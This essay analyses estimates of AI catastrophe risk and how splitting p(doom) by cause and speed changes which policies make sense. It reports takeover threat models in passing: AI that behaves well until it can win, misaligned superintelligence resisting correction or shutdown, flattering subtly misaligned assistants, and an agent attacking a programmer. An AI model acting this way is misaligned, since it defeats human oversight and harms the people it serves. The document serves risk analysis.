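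It also matters whom the advisers serve. A system that faithfully serves a ministry might protect the ministry's interests even against the minister. Defenders of the argument compare such leaders to the British king, who has no real say in many of the things officials do in his name. A critic replied that kings fought to keep their power rather than gradually becoming irrelevant, citing Charles I and Louis XVI, who were both executed. These examples suggest that rulers notice and resist losing power, which supports Davidson's case, but also that resistance can fail.

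Ordinary people may resist too. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group for describing feedback that makes the problem worse but not feedback that would correct it. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers did the same in the 1830s. Hollywood writers have already used strikes and collective bargaining to demand rules on AI. Many of the workers now under threat are highly skilled, so they may be better at organising than the machine-breakers were. Jedlička also expects Europe, China and the United States to change at different speeds because their institutions differ, which makes a uniform worldwide decline less likely.

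Resistance is likely, but it might not succeed. Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. A strike is also a much weaker threat to an employer who no longer needs workers, so resistance has its best chance early, while people still have something to withhold. It could also turn violent. Jedlička imagines a conflict between people who depend on the AI industry and people it has displaced. If that happened, a slow decline could end in a sudden war.

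Davidson also objects that a gradual problem can be studied as it develops, with help from better AI than exists today, whereas an AI takeover or a coup may leave no time to respond once the danger is obvious. He concludes that most work on gradual disempowerment can wait. Waiting would make sense if people kept their power to act in the meantime, but according to the gradual disempowerment argument, they would lose it. *Position* therefore calls for governments to pass a token tax while they still need their citizens.

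Davidson guesses that all humans losing power even though alignment is solved is a tenth as likely as extreme power concentration or a catastrophe from misalignment. By contrast, David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, puts the probability of doom by 2100 at 70% to 80%. Neither estimate comes from a model or a data set.

Someone who agrees with Davidson can still assign a sizeable share to gradual catastrophes. He finds it much more plausible that most people lose their influence while those who own and control AI keep theirs, which would be power concentration without a coup and would happen just as slowly. He also describes a version in which AI systems don't seek power but are subtly misaligned, and customers prefer the ones that flatter them and play down the danger. He found this more convincing than he had expected. So his objections mostly attribute the gradual risk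 to causes other than structural failure, and only partly reduce it.

### What each speed demands

For decisive risks, Kasirzadeh recommends the kind of central control that countries use to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, with international monitoring, strict rules for developers and a coordinated emergency response. Much of this work has to happen before anyone releases a model. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) suggests that developers announce how they will test for dangerous abilities, which results would trigger a stronger response and what security they would then add. China's government already classifies AI security incidents alongside natural disasters, and in April 2025 Xi Jinping called for early-warning and emergency-response systems.

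Tests will miss some dangers, so somebody also needs the authority and the means to halt a system already running. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) mentions earlier research on drastic measures such as shutting down the internet and setting off an electromagnetic pulse high in the atmosphere, which would disable electronics over a huge area. It warns that containing an incident may require either cooperation between countries or a violation of another country's sovereignty. An attack may last only days, so governments need to debate such questions beforehand. They also have to secure power grids, hospitals and data centres in advance, and ensure that leaders can't use emergency powers to stage a coup.

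These measures do little about a gradual catastrophe. People could lose their influence even if every model passed its safety tests, because the danger comes from how society uses the models together. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) notes that a gradual loss of control involves many systems and no single defining event. It concludes that much of the work has to come later in the causal chain, by managing how society adopts AI and making sure that people who lose their jobs can still meet their needs.

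Governments would first need to know what is happening. Kasirzadeh wants separate bodies to monitor different sectors and share their data, much as financial regulators look for risks that build up across many banks. Useful indicators might include the share of government revenue that comes from taxes on wages, how often officials overrule an AI recommendation, and how many days a hospital could operate without AI.

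*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, suggests watching teams of people and AI assistants, which will probably compete with unaided workers before fully autonomous systems do. If these teams win because they are more efficient, but their work reflects human values less well, the drift has begun while people still appear to be in charge. Nobody knows what level of any of these indicators is dangerous, and Kasirzadeh says researchers still need to work out the thresholds.

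The second task is to spread income and power widely enough that people keep some leverage. A token tax could pay for benefits, but a government that controls everyone's income can threaten to withdraw it. Giving citizens voting shares in AI companies might protect them better, as long as courts still enforced their ownership.

People also need decision rights that work in practice. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people can delegate a decision without losing control of it, as long as they can still overrule the system, replace it or change the arrangement. A city council that may legally dismiss its AI planner, but no longer employs anyone who can plan a road, has lost that control. Keeping it would mean paying for some human expertise that looks redundant. Davidson would object to going much further, since well-aligned AI might make many decisions better than people do, and refusing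 to delegate them would mean giving up those better decisions.

### Why waiting for a warning can fail

Governments often tighten safety rules only after a disaster. Many people hope for a similar warning from AI, an accident bad enough to make governments act but small enough to survive.

A sudden catastrophe may give no such warning. An influence-seeking system has a reason to behave well until it can win, so the first serious failure could be the catastrophe itself. According to Christiano's essay, developers who are good at correcting small failures may also prevent the medium-sized ones that would have persuaded everyone else of the danger. But they can hardly leave small failures uncorrected just to persuade people.

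Even a clear warning might change little. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which the winner takes almost everything and a disaster harms both competitors, whichever of them causes it. A warning convinces both that a disaster would be worse than they had thought. This makes winning and losing less attractive by the same amount, so neither has a new reason to slow down. If each thinks its own system is safer than its rival's, the warning makes both go faster. In the model, a warning helps only if it leads regulators to change the rewards, for example by making developers liable for the harm they cause.

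Real companies, unlike the competitors in the model, also have to consider employees, customers and public opinion. Amodei's call for slower progress was partly a response to the Hugging Face incident, a small warning event. How much the companies slow down will test the model better than what their chief executives write.

A gradual catastrophe would probably give plenty of warnings, but no single one that forces anybody to act. For example, *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) tests its criteria on ten incidents, including psychological harm to chatbot users. OpenAI had disclosed that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. No single event had set off an alarm, but the harm still met the criteria for international escalation. A more newsworthy incident, in which an AI agent publicly attacked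 a programmer who had rejected its code, met only the criteria for an alert.

Another of the ten incidents shows that people outside AI companies are likely to be the ones who notice a slow harm. More than 280 websites with links to Russian military intelligence had published propaganda so that AI models would learn from it, and ten major chatbots repeated its claims about a third of the time. Intelligence analysts, journalists and outside auditors found the pattern, but data from the AI systems did not reveal it. A company that monitors only its own models could easily miss harm that is spread across many companies.

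Governments also have limited attention. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a hypothetical government around 2049 that rushes aid to each industry when it visibly collapses but never deals with the slow decline in people's economic role. The scenario is speculative, but this habit is familiar in most governments.

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests borrowing from epidemiology. Officials would classify each type of incident by phase and investigate the types that are expanding rapidly, or that have become common without anyone controlling them, instead of reacting to whichever case goes viral. Legislators could go further and decide in advance what happens when an indicator reaches a certain level. For sudden risks, the equivalent is to act on a bad test result before anyone gets hurt. Both commitments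 will be hard to keep, because people who profit from AI will argue that the level was wrong.

### One total, two speeds

An example with invented numbers illustrates the effect on policy. Suppose two people both put the probability of AI catastrophe at 20%. The first assigns 16 percentage points to sudden catastrophes and 4 to gradual ones, and the second does the reverse. A government can either create strong powers to halt dangerous AI systems or reform its institutions so that people keep their income and influence. Halt powers would cut sudden risk by 50% and gradual risk by 5%. Reform would cut sudden risk by 5% and gradual risk by 40%.

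For the first person, halt powers leave a risk of 16% × 0.5 + 4% × 0.95 = 11.8%. The other results are calculated the same way.

| Division of the 20% | Halt powers | Institutional reform |
|---|---|---|
| 16 sudden, 4 gradual | 11.8% | 17.6% |
| 4 sudden, 16 gradual | 17.2% | 13.4% |

The two people should choose different policies. Unlike analysts A and B, they disagree only about which to prioritize, because each policy helps both of them. If the government adopts both policies and their effects multiply, the risk falls to about 9.9% for the first person and 11.0% for the second.

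The break-even split is 8.75 points of sudden risk. It is below 10 because halt powers remove half of the risk they target, while reform removes only two fifths.

### When speed decides whether a policy helps

Wide early deployment, in which companies release each new AI system to as many users as possible as soon as it works, may be good for one of these people and bad for the other. Its supporters argue that it exposes faults sooner, while the systems are still weak enough to correct. Users find problems that a laboratory would miss, and banks and hospitals learn to defend themselves in small steps. If companies kept their systems secret for years, the first failure that outsiders noticed might involve a far more powerful system.

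But people also come to rely on the AI systems they use. In a 2021 interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, Christiano imagined a world that had delegated its work to 100 billion AI employees. By then, he said, people would have no alternative, the AI systems could stop anyone who tried to undo the change, and almost everyone doing anything in the world, most of them AI, would want to keep things that way.

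Suppose early deployment multiplies sudden risk by 0.7 and gradual risk by 1.5. For the person with 16 points of sudden risk, total risk falls from 20% to 17.2%. For the person with 16 points of gradual risk, it rises to 26.8%. The policy lowers the total only for people who assign more than 12.5 of their 20 points to sudden catastrophes.

Both multipliers are open to dispute. Early deployment could increase sudden risk as well if the most dangerous systems behave well until they are strong, because it would reveal few of their faults and give them more access. It could also reduce gradual risk, since Jedlička's examples suggest that workers who lose their jobs early, while employers still need most of their colleagues, may organise in time to protect everyone's influence.

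How companies deploy AI could matter more than when they deploy it. A hospital might let AI diagnose patients but require its doctors to work without it one week a month, so that the hospital could still function if it had to switch the system off. If such precautions cut the gradual multiplier from 1.5 to 1.1, early deployment would lower the total for anyone with more than 5 points of sudden risk. The person with only 4 would end up at 20.4%, hardly worse than before. That person would probably still wonder whether hospitals and companies would keep paying for human skills they almost never need.

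## When is the single number enough?

Most of the examples so far kept the total probability at 20% and varied what made it up. People's actual estimates range from under 0.1% to over 90%, and those who defend using p(doom) think such large differences explain a lot about which policies people want.

Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast *Doom Debates*, regularly asks his guests for their p(doom). He concedes that if everybody accepted a range of 10% to 90%, arguing over 30% versus 70% would waste time. But more than a third of his guests don't accept that range, and some give figures like 0.1%. His best example is a debate between the physicist Max Tegmark and the policy writer Dean Ball, which he thought became much clearer once Tegmark said above 90% and Ball said below 0.1%. In his view, those two figures explain the difference in their policies well. Shapira thinks the question is the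 right one to start with, even though it may yield only about one bit of information, which is whether someone's number is in a sane range.

Other defenders point out that the alternatives to a number are vaguer. "I'm worried about AI" could mean 1% or 60%. Some AI safety researchers expect to die in an AI catastrophe but seem cheerful in person, and if someone asks them how big the risk is, they say "high", which is also what a climate scientist would say about climate change. Asking for a number usually gets them to say what they really think. The question still makes sense even though people can influence the outcome, just as a citizen in wartime can sensibly ask whether her country is likely to win. The answer can also change how people behave, since a researcher at an AI company who thinks the risk is 5% has a much better excuse for keeping quiet than one who thinks catastrophe is the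 default outcome.

A single probability of AI catastrophe is a good way to start a conversation. It can also settle a choice of policy, without being broken down by cause, if one policy does at least as well as the other against every cause, if one cause accounts for nearly all of the risk, or if everyone agrees that a policy helps and the only dispute is how much to spend on it.

### A policy that does no worse against any cause

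If one policy's multiplier is no higher than its rival's for any of the four causes, its weighted average is no higher either, whatever the weights. Analysts A and B would then rank the two policies the same way. They wouldn't need to measure the multipliers, only to judge which policy does better against each cause. Unless the total probability is very high, they would need it only to decide whether the better policy is worth its price.

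Some people expect such policies to be common. One commenter on the LessWrong post *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* recalled a fruitless argument about the value of free speech. Once he described the rules he wanted for social media, he and his opponent quickly agreed on what to do. He bets that asking people which AI policies they prefer would work better than asking for their p(doom). Independent audits, and information security that also restricts executives, look like good candidates because both probably lower all four risks.

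The "off switch" that MIRI wants governments to build is a harder case. Governments would identify the developers of advanced AI, track the hardware, confine the work to a few monitored sites and agree on who can order a shutdown. MIRI wants to prevent superintelligence, but it hopes for wider support because the same system would help with smaller accidents, such as AI systems that get stuck in a loop and clog the internet. The switch could plausibly reduce misalignment, misuse and some structural failures. But it could also concentrate power, since whoever controls it might turn off everyone's AI except their own.

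Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, raises a similar worry in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026). He thinks the case for "building the brakes", so that we can slow down if the evidence gets worse, is quite strong. But he worries that many international versions would concentrate power, and that some would give up ground to authoritarian states. The easiest version to design is a ban on further progress. If countries also want to approve one another's next systems once they are safe, they may have to share their algorithms, which pushes them towards a single joint project.

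A policy that slightly raises one risk can still lower the total. Suppose an off switch cuts three of the risks by 20% each but raises the risk from power concentration by 5%. It still lowers the total for anyone who attributes less than 80% of their total risk to power concentration. If it raises that risk by 50% instead, the threshold falls to about 29%, and B, who attributes 60% to power concentration, should oppose it. So it is worth estimating how much a policy raises one risk before rejecting it, if it lowers all the others.

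Even when two policies are both better than doing nothing, if there is money for only one, the choice can depend on how the total risk is split between misalignment and misuse. Suppose audits cut misalignment risk by 20% and misuse risk by 10%, while a program to make hospitals and power grids more resilient cuts misuse risk by 40% but doesn't affect misalignment risk. For someone who attributes 14 percentage points of risk to misalignment and 3 to misuse, audits reduce the total by 3.1 points and resilience reduces it by 1.2. For someone who reverses those estimates, audits reduce it by 2.0 points and resilience by 5.6.

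### When one cause holds nearly all of the risk

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and Nate Soares, its president, put their conclusion in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. MIRI's *The Problem*, which both reviewed, makes the same case more briefly. Engineers train modern AI systems without designing their inner workings, and nobody can yet check what aims a system has picked up. Training tends to produce stand-ins for the intended aim, much as evolution selected people for having surviving children and produced people who like sugar. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a smarter-than-human system with the wrong aims would resist correction, because being changed or stopped would keep it from achieving them as fully. It would also compete with people for resources they need to live, and it would win.

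If all of that is right, other worries about superintelligence mostly disappear. B fears that a small group will rule through obedient AI, but on this view superintelligence obeys nobody and kills its owners along with everyone else. MIRI therefore says it makes no difference whether a company, an army, a democracy or a dictatorship builds it.

When one cause accounts for nearly all of the risk, a policy's side effects on the other causes rarely change the ranking of policies. If the total probability is 20% and misalignment accounts for 19 points of it, a policy that halves the misalignment risk removes 9.5 points. It raises the total only if the one remaining point grows to more than 10.5. If misalignment accounts for 12 points, the same policy removes 6, and it raises the total if the other 8 points grow by more than 75%. A policy that gives one organisation control of the technology could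 plausibly have that effect.

MIRI's research leadership puts the probability of extinction "upward of 90%" if governments don't respond aggressively and soon, and concludes that the world must stop trying to build superintelligence until someone knows how to align it. Someone else with a number that high might not want a halt. Suppose they reach 90% because they believe that models already on the internet will let terrorists design plagues. Stopping the development of new models wouldn't recall the old ones, so this person should care more about vaccines and checks on companies that sell DNA.

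Even when the cause of the catastrophe is specified, the halt is justified only if the alternatives are worse. The obvious alternative is a huge, well-funded program to solve alignment. MIRI expects this to fail because the field has too few experts who can tell a sound proposal from a fatal one, and whoever ran the program would have trouble identifying them among the people with an incentive to oversell their ideas. MIRI also thinks that regulation by the United States and a few allies wouldn't be enough, and that the necessary research could take several generations. Someone who agreed that misaligned superintelligence is 90% likely to kill everyone, but thought that 10,000 good researchers could solve alignment in five years, would have a reason to fund the researchers first.

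Critics of the book accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of failing to justify extreme confidence. *Bentham’s Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* replies that their thesis is about what would happen if anyone built superintelligence with modern methods, not about how confident readers should be. That seems right, and it means that the argument for a halt depends little on the 90% and mostly on premises about alignment, which are disputed. A review in Lawfare calls the central thesis unproven because it depends on three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI's attempt to take over would succeed, and what happens beforehand.

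The blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog estimates a 2.6% chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone, and about an 8% chance that people use AI to bring about such an outcome in some other way. Since roughly three quarters of the risk he estimates comes from causes other than misalignment, he can't adopt the book's conclusion just by scaling down its probability. He might still favor a halt, but the case for it would have to rest mainly on how it affected those other causes.

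People who are very worried about superintelligence also disagree about how to stop it. In *Against SURA* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander supports working for a global pause, ideally for decades, but opposes a safety-minded company stopping on its own regardless of what its rivals do. If the race continues, he would rather have that company in front, so that it can use its lead for alignment research with AI systems on the brink of superintelligence. Geoffrey Irving, who puts the risk at about 50%, replied in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026) that a company could stop training stronger models, move its staff to alignment and products, and start again if nobody followed. They disagree largely about how rival companies would react, and a more exact p(doom) from either of them wouldn't help resolve that.

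Coxon and Hubinger both fear that AI could kill everyone, but they disagree about Anthropic. According to posts reproduced in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith, 2026), Coxon resigned because he thought neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, while Hubinger believed Anthropic was trying its best.

In a thread reprinted in *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, Yudkowsky complains that he spent two decades telling people to stop trading made-up AI arrival dates at parties, and that they then started trading p(doom) instead. Like other critics, he objects that the number leaves out what people do about the risk and can hide very different ideas of how things work. He also thinks that most people lack the training to give a meaningful number, and that it mainly serves as "some sort of weird astrological sign".

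He would rather ask, "What is the minimum necessary and sufficient policy that you think would prevent extinction?" An answer would cover both the cause and the remedy, and his own would give a government far more information than "over 90%". But commenters asked whose policy he meant, and whether "prevent" means lowering the risk to 10%, 1% or zero. Someone who thinks extinction is unlikely could also answer "none", whether they put the probability at 3% or at one in a million. One commenter thought it would be crazy to discuss the risk of an AI takeover without ever giving an overall estimate, though he finds estimates for particular plans and circumstances more useful.

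### When only the price is in dispute

Shapira's defence is at its best when two people agree that a policy would reduce the risk and disagree about whether it is worth the cost. If f is the fraction of the total R that the policy removes, L the loss in a catastrophe and C the policy's cost, they should support the policy when

f × R × L > C.

By A's estimates, the national project removes 36% of the risk. That is 7.2 percentage points if the total risk is 20%, but only 0.72 points if it is 2%. If the project's downsides are as bad as adding one percentage point to the chance of catastrophe, it is worth supporting only when the total risk is above 1/0.36, or about 2.8%. Someone who puts the risk at 20% should therefore support it, and someone who puts it at 2% should not.

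This explains why Shapira doesn't care whether a guest says 30% or 70%. Both are far above the line, while 0.1% is far below it. But the line's position depends on how burdensome the policy is. By Gowers's arithmetic, one percentage point of extinction risk amounts to more than 80 million lives in expectation, and few policies would do comparable harm. Even someone who puts the risk at 0.1% should accept quite a lot of inconvenience to remove 36% of it, because that would save almost three million lives in expectation. So a low total risk is a much better argument against a worldwide halt than against an audit.

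The rule also requires people to agree on whether the project raises or lowers the risk. By B's estimates, the project raises the risk by almost half, so B shouldn't pay anything for it, whatever the total risk is.

Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, applies a rule of this kind in *Cutting AI safety down to size*. She considers a 5% chance of extinction or catastrophe more than enough reason to seek a pause, and says that differences above this generally don't affect what people should do. If a pause halved a 5% risk, it would remove 2.5 percentage points, so her threshold implies that she thinks a reduction of that size outweighs the drawbacks of a pause. Her own estimate for the worst outcomes has risen from 20–40% in 2023 to about 60%, and she would have wanted a pause throughout.

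Elmore also gives a reason to be careful with Shapira's evidence. She alleges that some people in AI safety arrive at totals above 90% because they are strong libertarians, who can justify restricting developers only if disaster is nearly certain. Their politics would then help to produce the number, so the number would match the policies they favour without explaining why they favour them. Another commenter, with several years in the field, disagreed and said people there commonly argue that even 1%, 5% or 10% justifies taking the risk very seriously. Neither had much evidence. But Elmore is surely right that libertarianism is a separate premise. Someone who believes developers may build anything that isn't certain to kill everyone isn't weighing risks against benefits, so a total of 40% won't persuade them.

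Katja Grace, a co-founder of AI Impacts, which has long surveyed AI researchers, thinks the downsides of caution are small. In *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), she calls the stakes of overregulating AI "minuscule" compared with those of underregulating it. She also sees little risk that a halt would last for an extremely long time. She compares people who worry about this to someone who is on fire but doesn't want the fire put out in case they can never get warm again.

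Three weeks later, the pseudonymous wolajacy argued the opposite in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (2026). The essay accepts that superintelligence carries a moderate existential risk, but considers it worse never to build it. It also expects that a pause would fairly easily become permanent, because progress depends on huge investment, investors are easily frightened, and once the money stopped, further progress would come only from slow improvements in computer chips.

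These two could agree on the total and still disagree about a pause. In an invented example, both put the risk of building superintelligence now at 20% and think that waiting a few years would cut it to 12.8%. Both consider never building it half as bad as a catastrophe, so a permanent pause is as bad as a 50% risk of one. But one thinks there is a 5% chance that the pause never ends, and the other thinks there is a 60% chance.

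| Chance that the pause never ends | Expected loss with a pause | Expected loss without one |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14.7 | 20 |
| 60% | 35.1 | 20 |

Here a certain catastrophe counts as a loss of 100. A pause is worthwhile if the chance that it never ends is below about 19%. The total probability of catastrophe still matters, because someone who thinks a pause has a 60% chance of being permanent should support the pause anyway if their total is above about 40%. If never building superintelligence is only a tenth as bad as a catastrophe, even a permanent pause is better than a 20% risk of catastrophe.

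Besides the total, the two authors disagree about whether a pause would end and, probably, about how much humanity would lose if it didn't. They may also disagree about whether waiting helps, since wolajacy suspects that now is the best chance people will ever get.

There is some evidence about whether pauses end. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* cites the bans on human cloning and on editing genes that children inherit, and says it is unclear whether they will ever be lifted. But hardly anybody stands to make money from cloning people, while many of the world's largest companies would press to restart AI development. *AI pause the case for ASAP* argues that a pause now would make later pauses much more likely, which it presents as an advantage but wolajacy would presumably see as a danger.

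Carlsmith gives a reason to doubt that progress would slow to the pace of improvements in computer chips. Research on better algorithms is much harder to monitor than large computing centres, so it might well continue during a pause and make any hardware outside the ban more powerful. A permanent halt is therefore less likely than wolajacy fears, but a pause might also protect people for less time than its supporters hope.

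Grace's claim about the stakes also understates the harm that badly designed regulation can do. She says such regulation will very often just slow AI down by accident, and she treats this, like overregulation, as a minor harm. That may be true of clumsy paperwork, but not of a pause that leaves one government in charge of the world's most advanced AI, or that democracies observe and dictatorships don't. For someone who shares B's fears, such a pause could raise the total probability of catastrophe, and whether to support it would again depend on how they divide the risk.

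## What should be reported with the total, if every number is a guess?

Anyone who doubts that experts can estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe should probably doubt even more that they can divide it between causes. When people add guesses together, some of the errors cancel. Suppose someone gives each of four causes 5 percentage points, and each guess is typically off by 3 points in a random direction. The total of 20 is then typically off by about 6 points, or 30%, whereas each part is typically off by 60%. A critic could fairly object that a breakdown gives readers four numbers that are each less reliable than the total.

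### The case against using any of the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that even the total is too unreliable for governments to use. A forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic by pointing to similar past cases, a tested theory or a good track record. Narayanan and Kapoor think people who forecast AI catastrophe have none of these.

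Forecasters have looked for a reference class, a set of similar past cases, in animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these cases is evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has seen an asteroid end a civilisation, but astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear weapons tests help them estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests. This works for asteroids because they are a purely physical system, whereas the danger from AI depends on inventions nobody has made yet and on what governments do about them.

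Someone with an excellent record of forecasting elections and wars could be wildly wrong about extinction without anyone being able to tell. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. One always reports it. The other does the same, but never goes below 1%, and so overstates a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of ten thousand. Showing reliably that the first forecaster is better would take around a hundred million predictions with one standard scoring method, and around a trillion with another.

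They also point to a 2022 forecasting tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters spent months trying to persuade one another. A quarter of the AI experts still put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it close to zero. Few people changed their minds, although the organisers paid them for persuading others. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign" and says that averaging many hunches produces only another hunch.

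Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion is partly about legitimacy. A government that stops a company from publishing its model's weights burdens the company and its users, and owes them a reason they could accept. An expert's feeling that the risk is about 10% is a weak reason. They prefer policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible.

Some forecasters are trying to build a track record on smaller disasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) is a dashboard of weekly forecasts by several leading AI models, with separate figures for biological and cyber risks. The models also forecast how the risks would change if AI advanced faster or slower than expected. According to Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, the disasters range from a thousand deaths to the death of a tenth of humanity.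 He reports that the models give AI a less than 0.5% chance of causing the largest kind by 2030 and a less than 5% chance by 2050. Harford likes that people can check the forecasts of smaller losses, which might also tell us something about larger ones. But Narayanan and Kapoor's example of two forecasters shows that a good record on common events reveals little about rare ones.

Harford, an economics columnist, has another reason to be sceptical of p(doom). He retells a story about a large mainframe maker whose planners forecast world demand for computing power. The forecast may have been perfectly accurate, but the planners hadn't thought seriously about whether the demand would be for mainframes or for laptops and game consoles. Harford says they should have thrown away their graphs and hired a science-fiction writer.

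This is a good argument against relying on the total, but it is also a reason to break the total into parts. A rough guess that half of the demand would move to small machines would have helped the planners more than another decimal place on the total. The guess would have been less reliable than the forecast they had, but more useful, because it was relevant to what the company should build.

### How much precision a choice requires

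To choose between two policies, people only need to know which side of the break-even split they are on. The national project and wide dispersal broke even when misalignment made up about 9.2 of the 20 points of total risk, or 46%. This assumes that misuse and structural failure together stay at a quarter of the total. Someone who thinks misalignment makes up anywhere between 55% and 70% of the risk should prefer the project, whether their total is 2% or 25%.

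Narayanan and Kapoor make this kind of judgment themselves when they write that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk, which means its overall multiplier is probably above 1. They don't need a total to believe that. One of their readers objected that if forecasts are so unreliable, nobody can be confident about this either, and asked why policies should have to help if the risk is negligible but not if it is high. The reader seems right that the doubt applies to multipliers too. But a government can't avoid the question by refusing to make estimates, because leaving AI unrestricted is also a policy that affects each of the risks.

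Another reader pointed out that with asteroids, we can estimate the danger if nobody does anything and then how much a defence would reduce it. AI has no such baseline, because companies make their systems more controllable in the ordinary course of building products that customers want. An official can still use probabilities to compare the project directly with dispersal, without imagining a world in which nobody tries to make AI safe, so the reader went too far in concluding that they are useless here.

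The reliability of the shares also depends on whether people's errors affect all the causes alike. The calculation at the start of this section assumed that the errors were independent. But Paul Christiano said his answer might be 33% one day and 66% another, and that swing may come from a general mood. If a gloomy mood doubles someone's estimate for every cause, the total doubles but each cause's share of it stays the same. The shares would then be more reliable than the total. If the mood comes from reading a frightening article about bioweapons, only the estimate for misuse goes up, and the shares change too. Nobody seems to have tested which is more common, though it would be easy to ask the same experts for a breakdown twice, a month apart.

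Ranges are useful even when several numbers are uncertain at once. Suppose analyst A, who gives misalignment 14 of the 20 points and power concentration 1, admits that the true split might be 11 and 4. A also admits that the project might cut the risk of misalignment by a fifth instead of a half, and might triple the risk of power concentration instead of doubling it.

| What turns out worse than A expected | Risk under the project | Risk under dispersal |
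|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.8% | 23.9% |
| The split | 17.3% | 21.5% |
| The project's effect on misalignment | 17.0% | 23.9% |
| The project's effect on power concentration | 13.8% | 23.9% |
| All three | 24.6% | 21.5% |

The project is still the better choice if A has made any one or two of these mistakes, though in one case it leads by only 0.2 points. Dispersal becomes better only when A has made all three. So A can be unsure of every number in the calculation and still have good reason to prefer the project.

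Many people's ranges will include the break-even split. Someone who thinks misalignment could account for anywhere from 30% to 60% of the total needs either a third policy or evidence that would narrow the range.

### What it is worth to learn the split

The official who thought A and B equally likely to be right chose dispersal, which left her with an expected risk of 19.5%. Learning the true split before choosing would lower that to 13.95%, a reduction of 5.55 percentage points, which is more than most safety measures could be expected to achieve.

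A study could help her even if it could not establish the split for certain. Suppose it identifies the right analyst four times out of five. If the result favours A, she should choose the project and expect a risk of 16.1%. If it favours B, she should keep dispersal and expect about 16.9%. On average, the study lowers her risk by 3 points, to about 16.5%, which is more than half the reduction that certainty would give her. A study has to be right more than about 56% of the time to help, because below that she would choose dispersal whatever it found.

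If a better estimate changed the total but not the shares, she might be willing to spend more or less money on safety, but she would still pick dispersal.

Research on disagreement about AI risk has mostly focused on the total. In an earlier study, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people, some of whom put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and some at 0.12%. They looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their beliefs the most. This is a sensible way to study people whose estimates differ more than a hundredfold. But an official choosing between the project and dispersal would need questions whose answers would shift her estimate of the risk from one cause to another. For instance, she might ask whether auditors can find a hidden aim deliberately planted in a model, or whether any government has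 used AI to get around officials who refused an order. If the auditors failed, both misalignment and secret loyalties would look more dangerous, so even a striking result might not change the split between causes. The second question would be more useful to her, because a yes would mostly raise her estimate of the risk from power concentration.

### How the choice of event can reverse a ranking

Even people who agree on every probability can rank policies differently if they are estimating different events. Christiano's 2023 estimate of 46% consisted of 22 percentage points for AI takeover, 9 for most humans dying in some other way, and 15 for humanity spoiling its future without a takeover. Suppose a secretive crash program on alignment would halve the risk of takeover but raise the other two risks by 20%, because it alarms rival governments and concentrates power. Suppose also that a set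 of arms treaties and democratic reforms would leave the risk of takeover unchanged but cut the other two by 40%.

Someone concerned about takeover would choose the crash program, which gives it a probability of 11%, compared with 22% under the treaties. Counting every way of ruining the future favors the treaties, at 36.4% compared with 39.8% under the program. In Christiano's estimate for most humans dying, 11 percentage points came from takeover and 9 from other causes. If the policies affect these deaths in the same proportions as before, the probability of most humans dying is almost the same under both.

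| Event | Crash program | Treaties and reforms |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 11% | 22% |
| Most humans die | 16.3% | 16.4% |
| Humanity irreversibly messes up its future | 39.8% | 36.4% |

A newspaper that reported only "a leading researcher supports the crash program because it halves the risk of doom" could describe the risk of takeover accurately but badly mislead readers about everything else. More forecasting wouldn't resolve this disagreement, because it is about which outcomes to count and how much weight to give each. If a spoiled future without a takeover is less than about 62% as bad as the other outcomes, the crash program is better even on the broadest definition. Anyone who reports a total should therefore first say which event it covers.

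### Estimates built from stages

Some researchers try to make their guesses easier to examine by splitting a catastrophe into stages. They multiply the probabilities of the stages because every stage has to happen for the catastrophe to occur, whereas the probabilities of the causes in A's and B's tables are added.

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) gave six premises about what would happen by 2070 and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones were true.

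| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can build, at a feasible cost, AI systems that plan, understand how to gain power and outperform the best humans at important tasks | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of them seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
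| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

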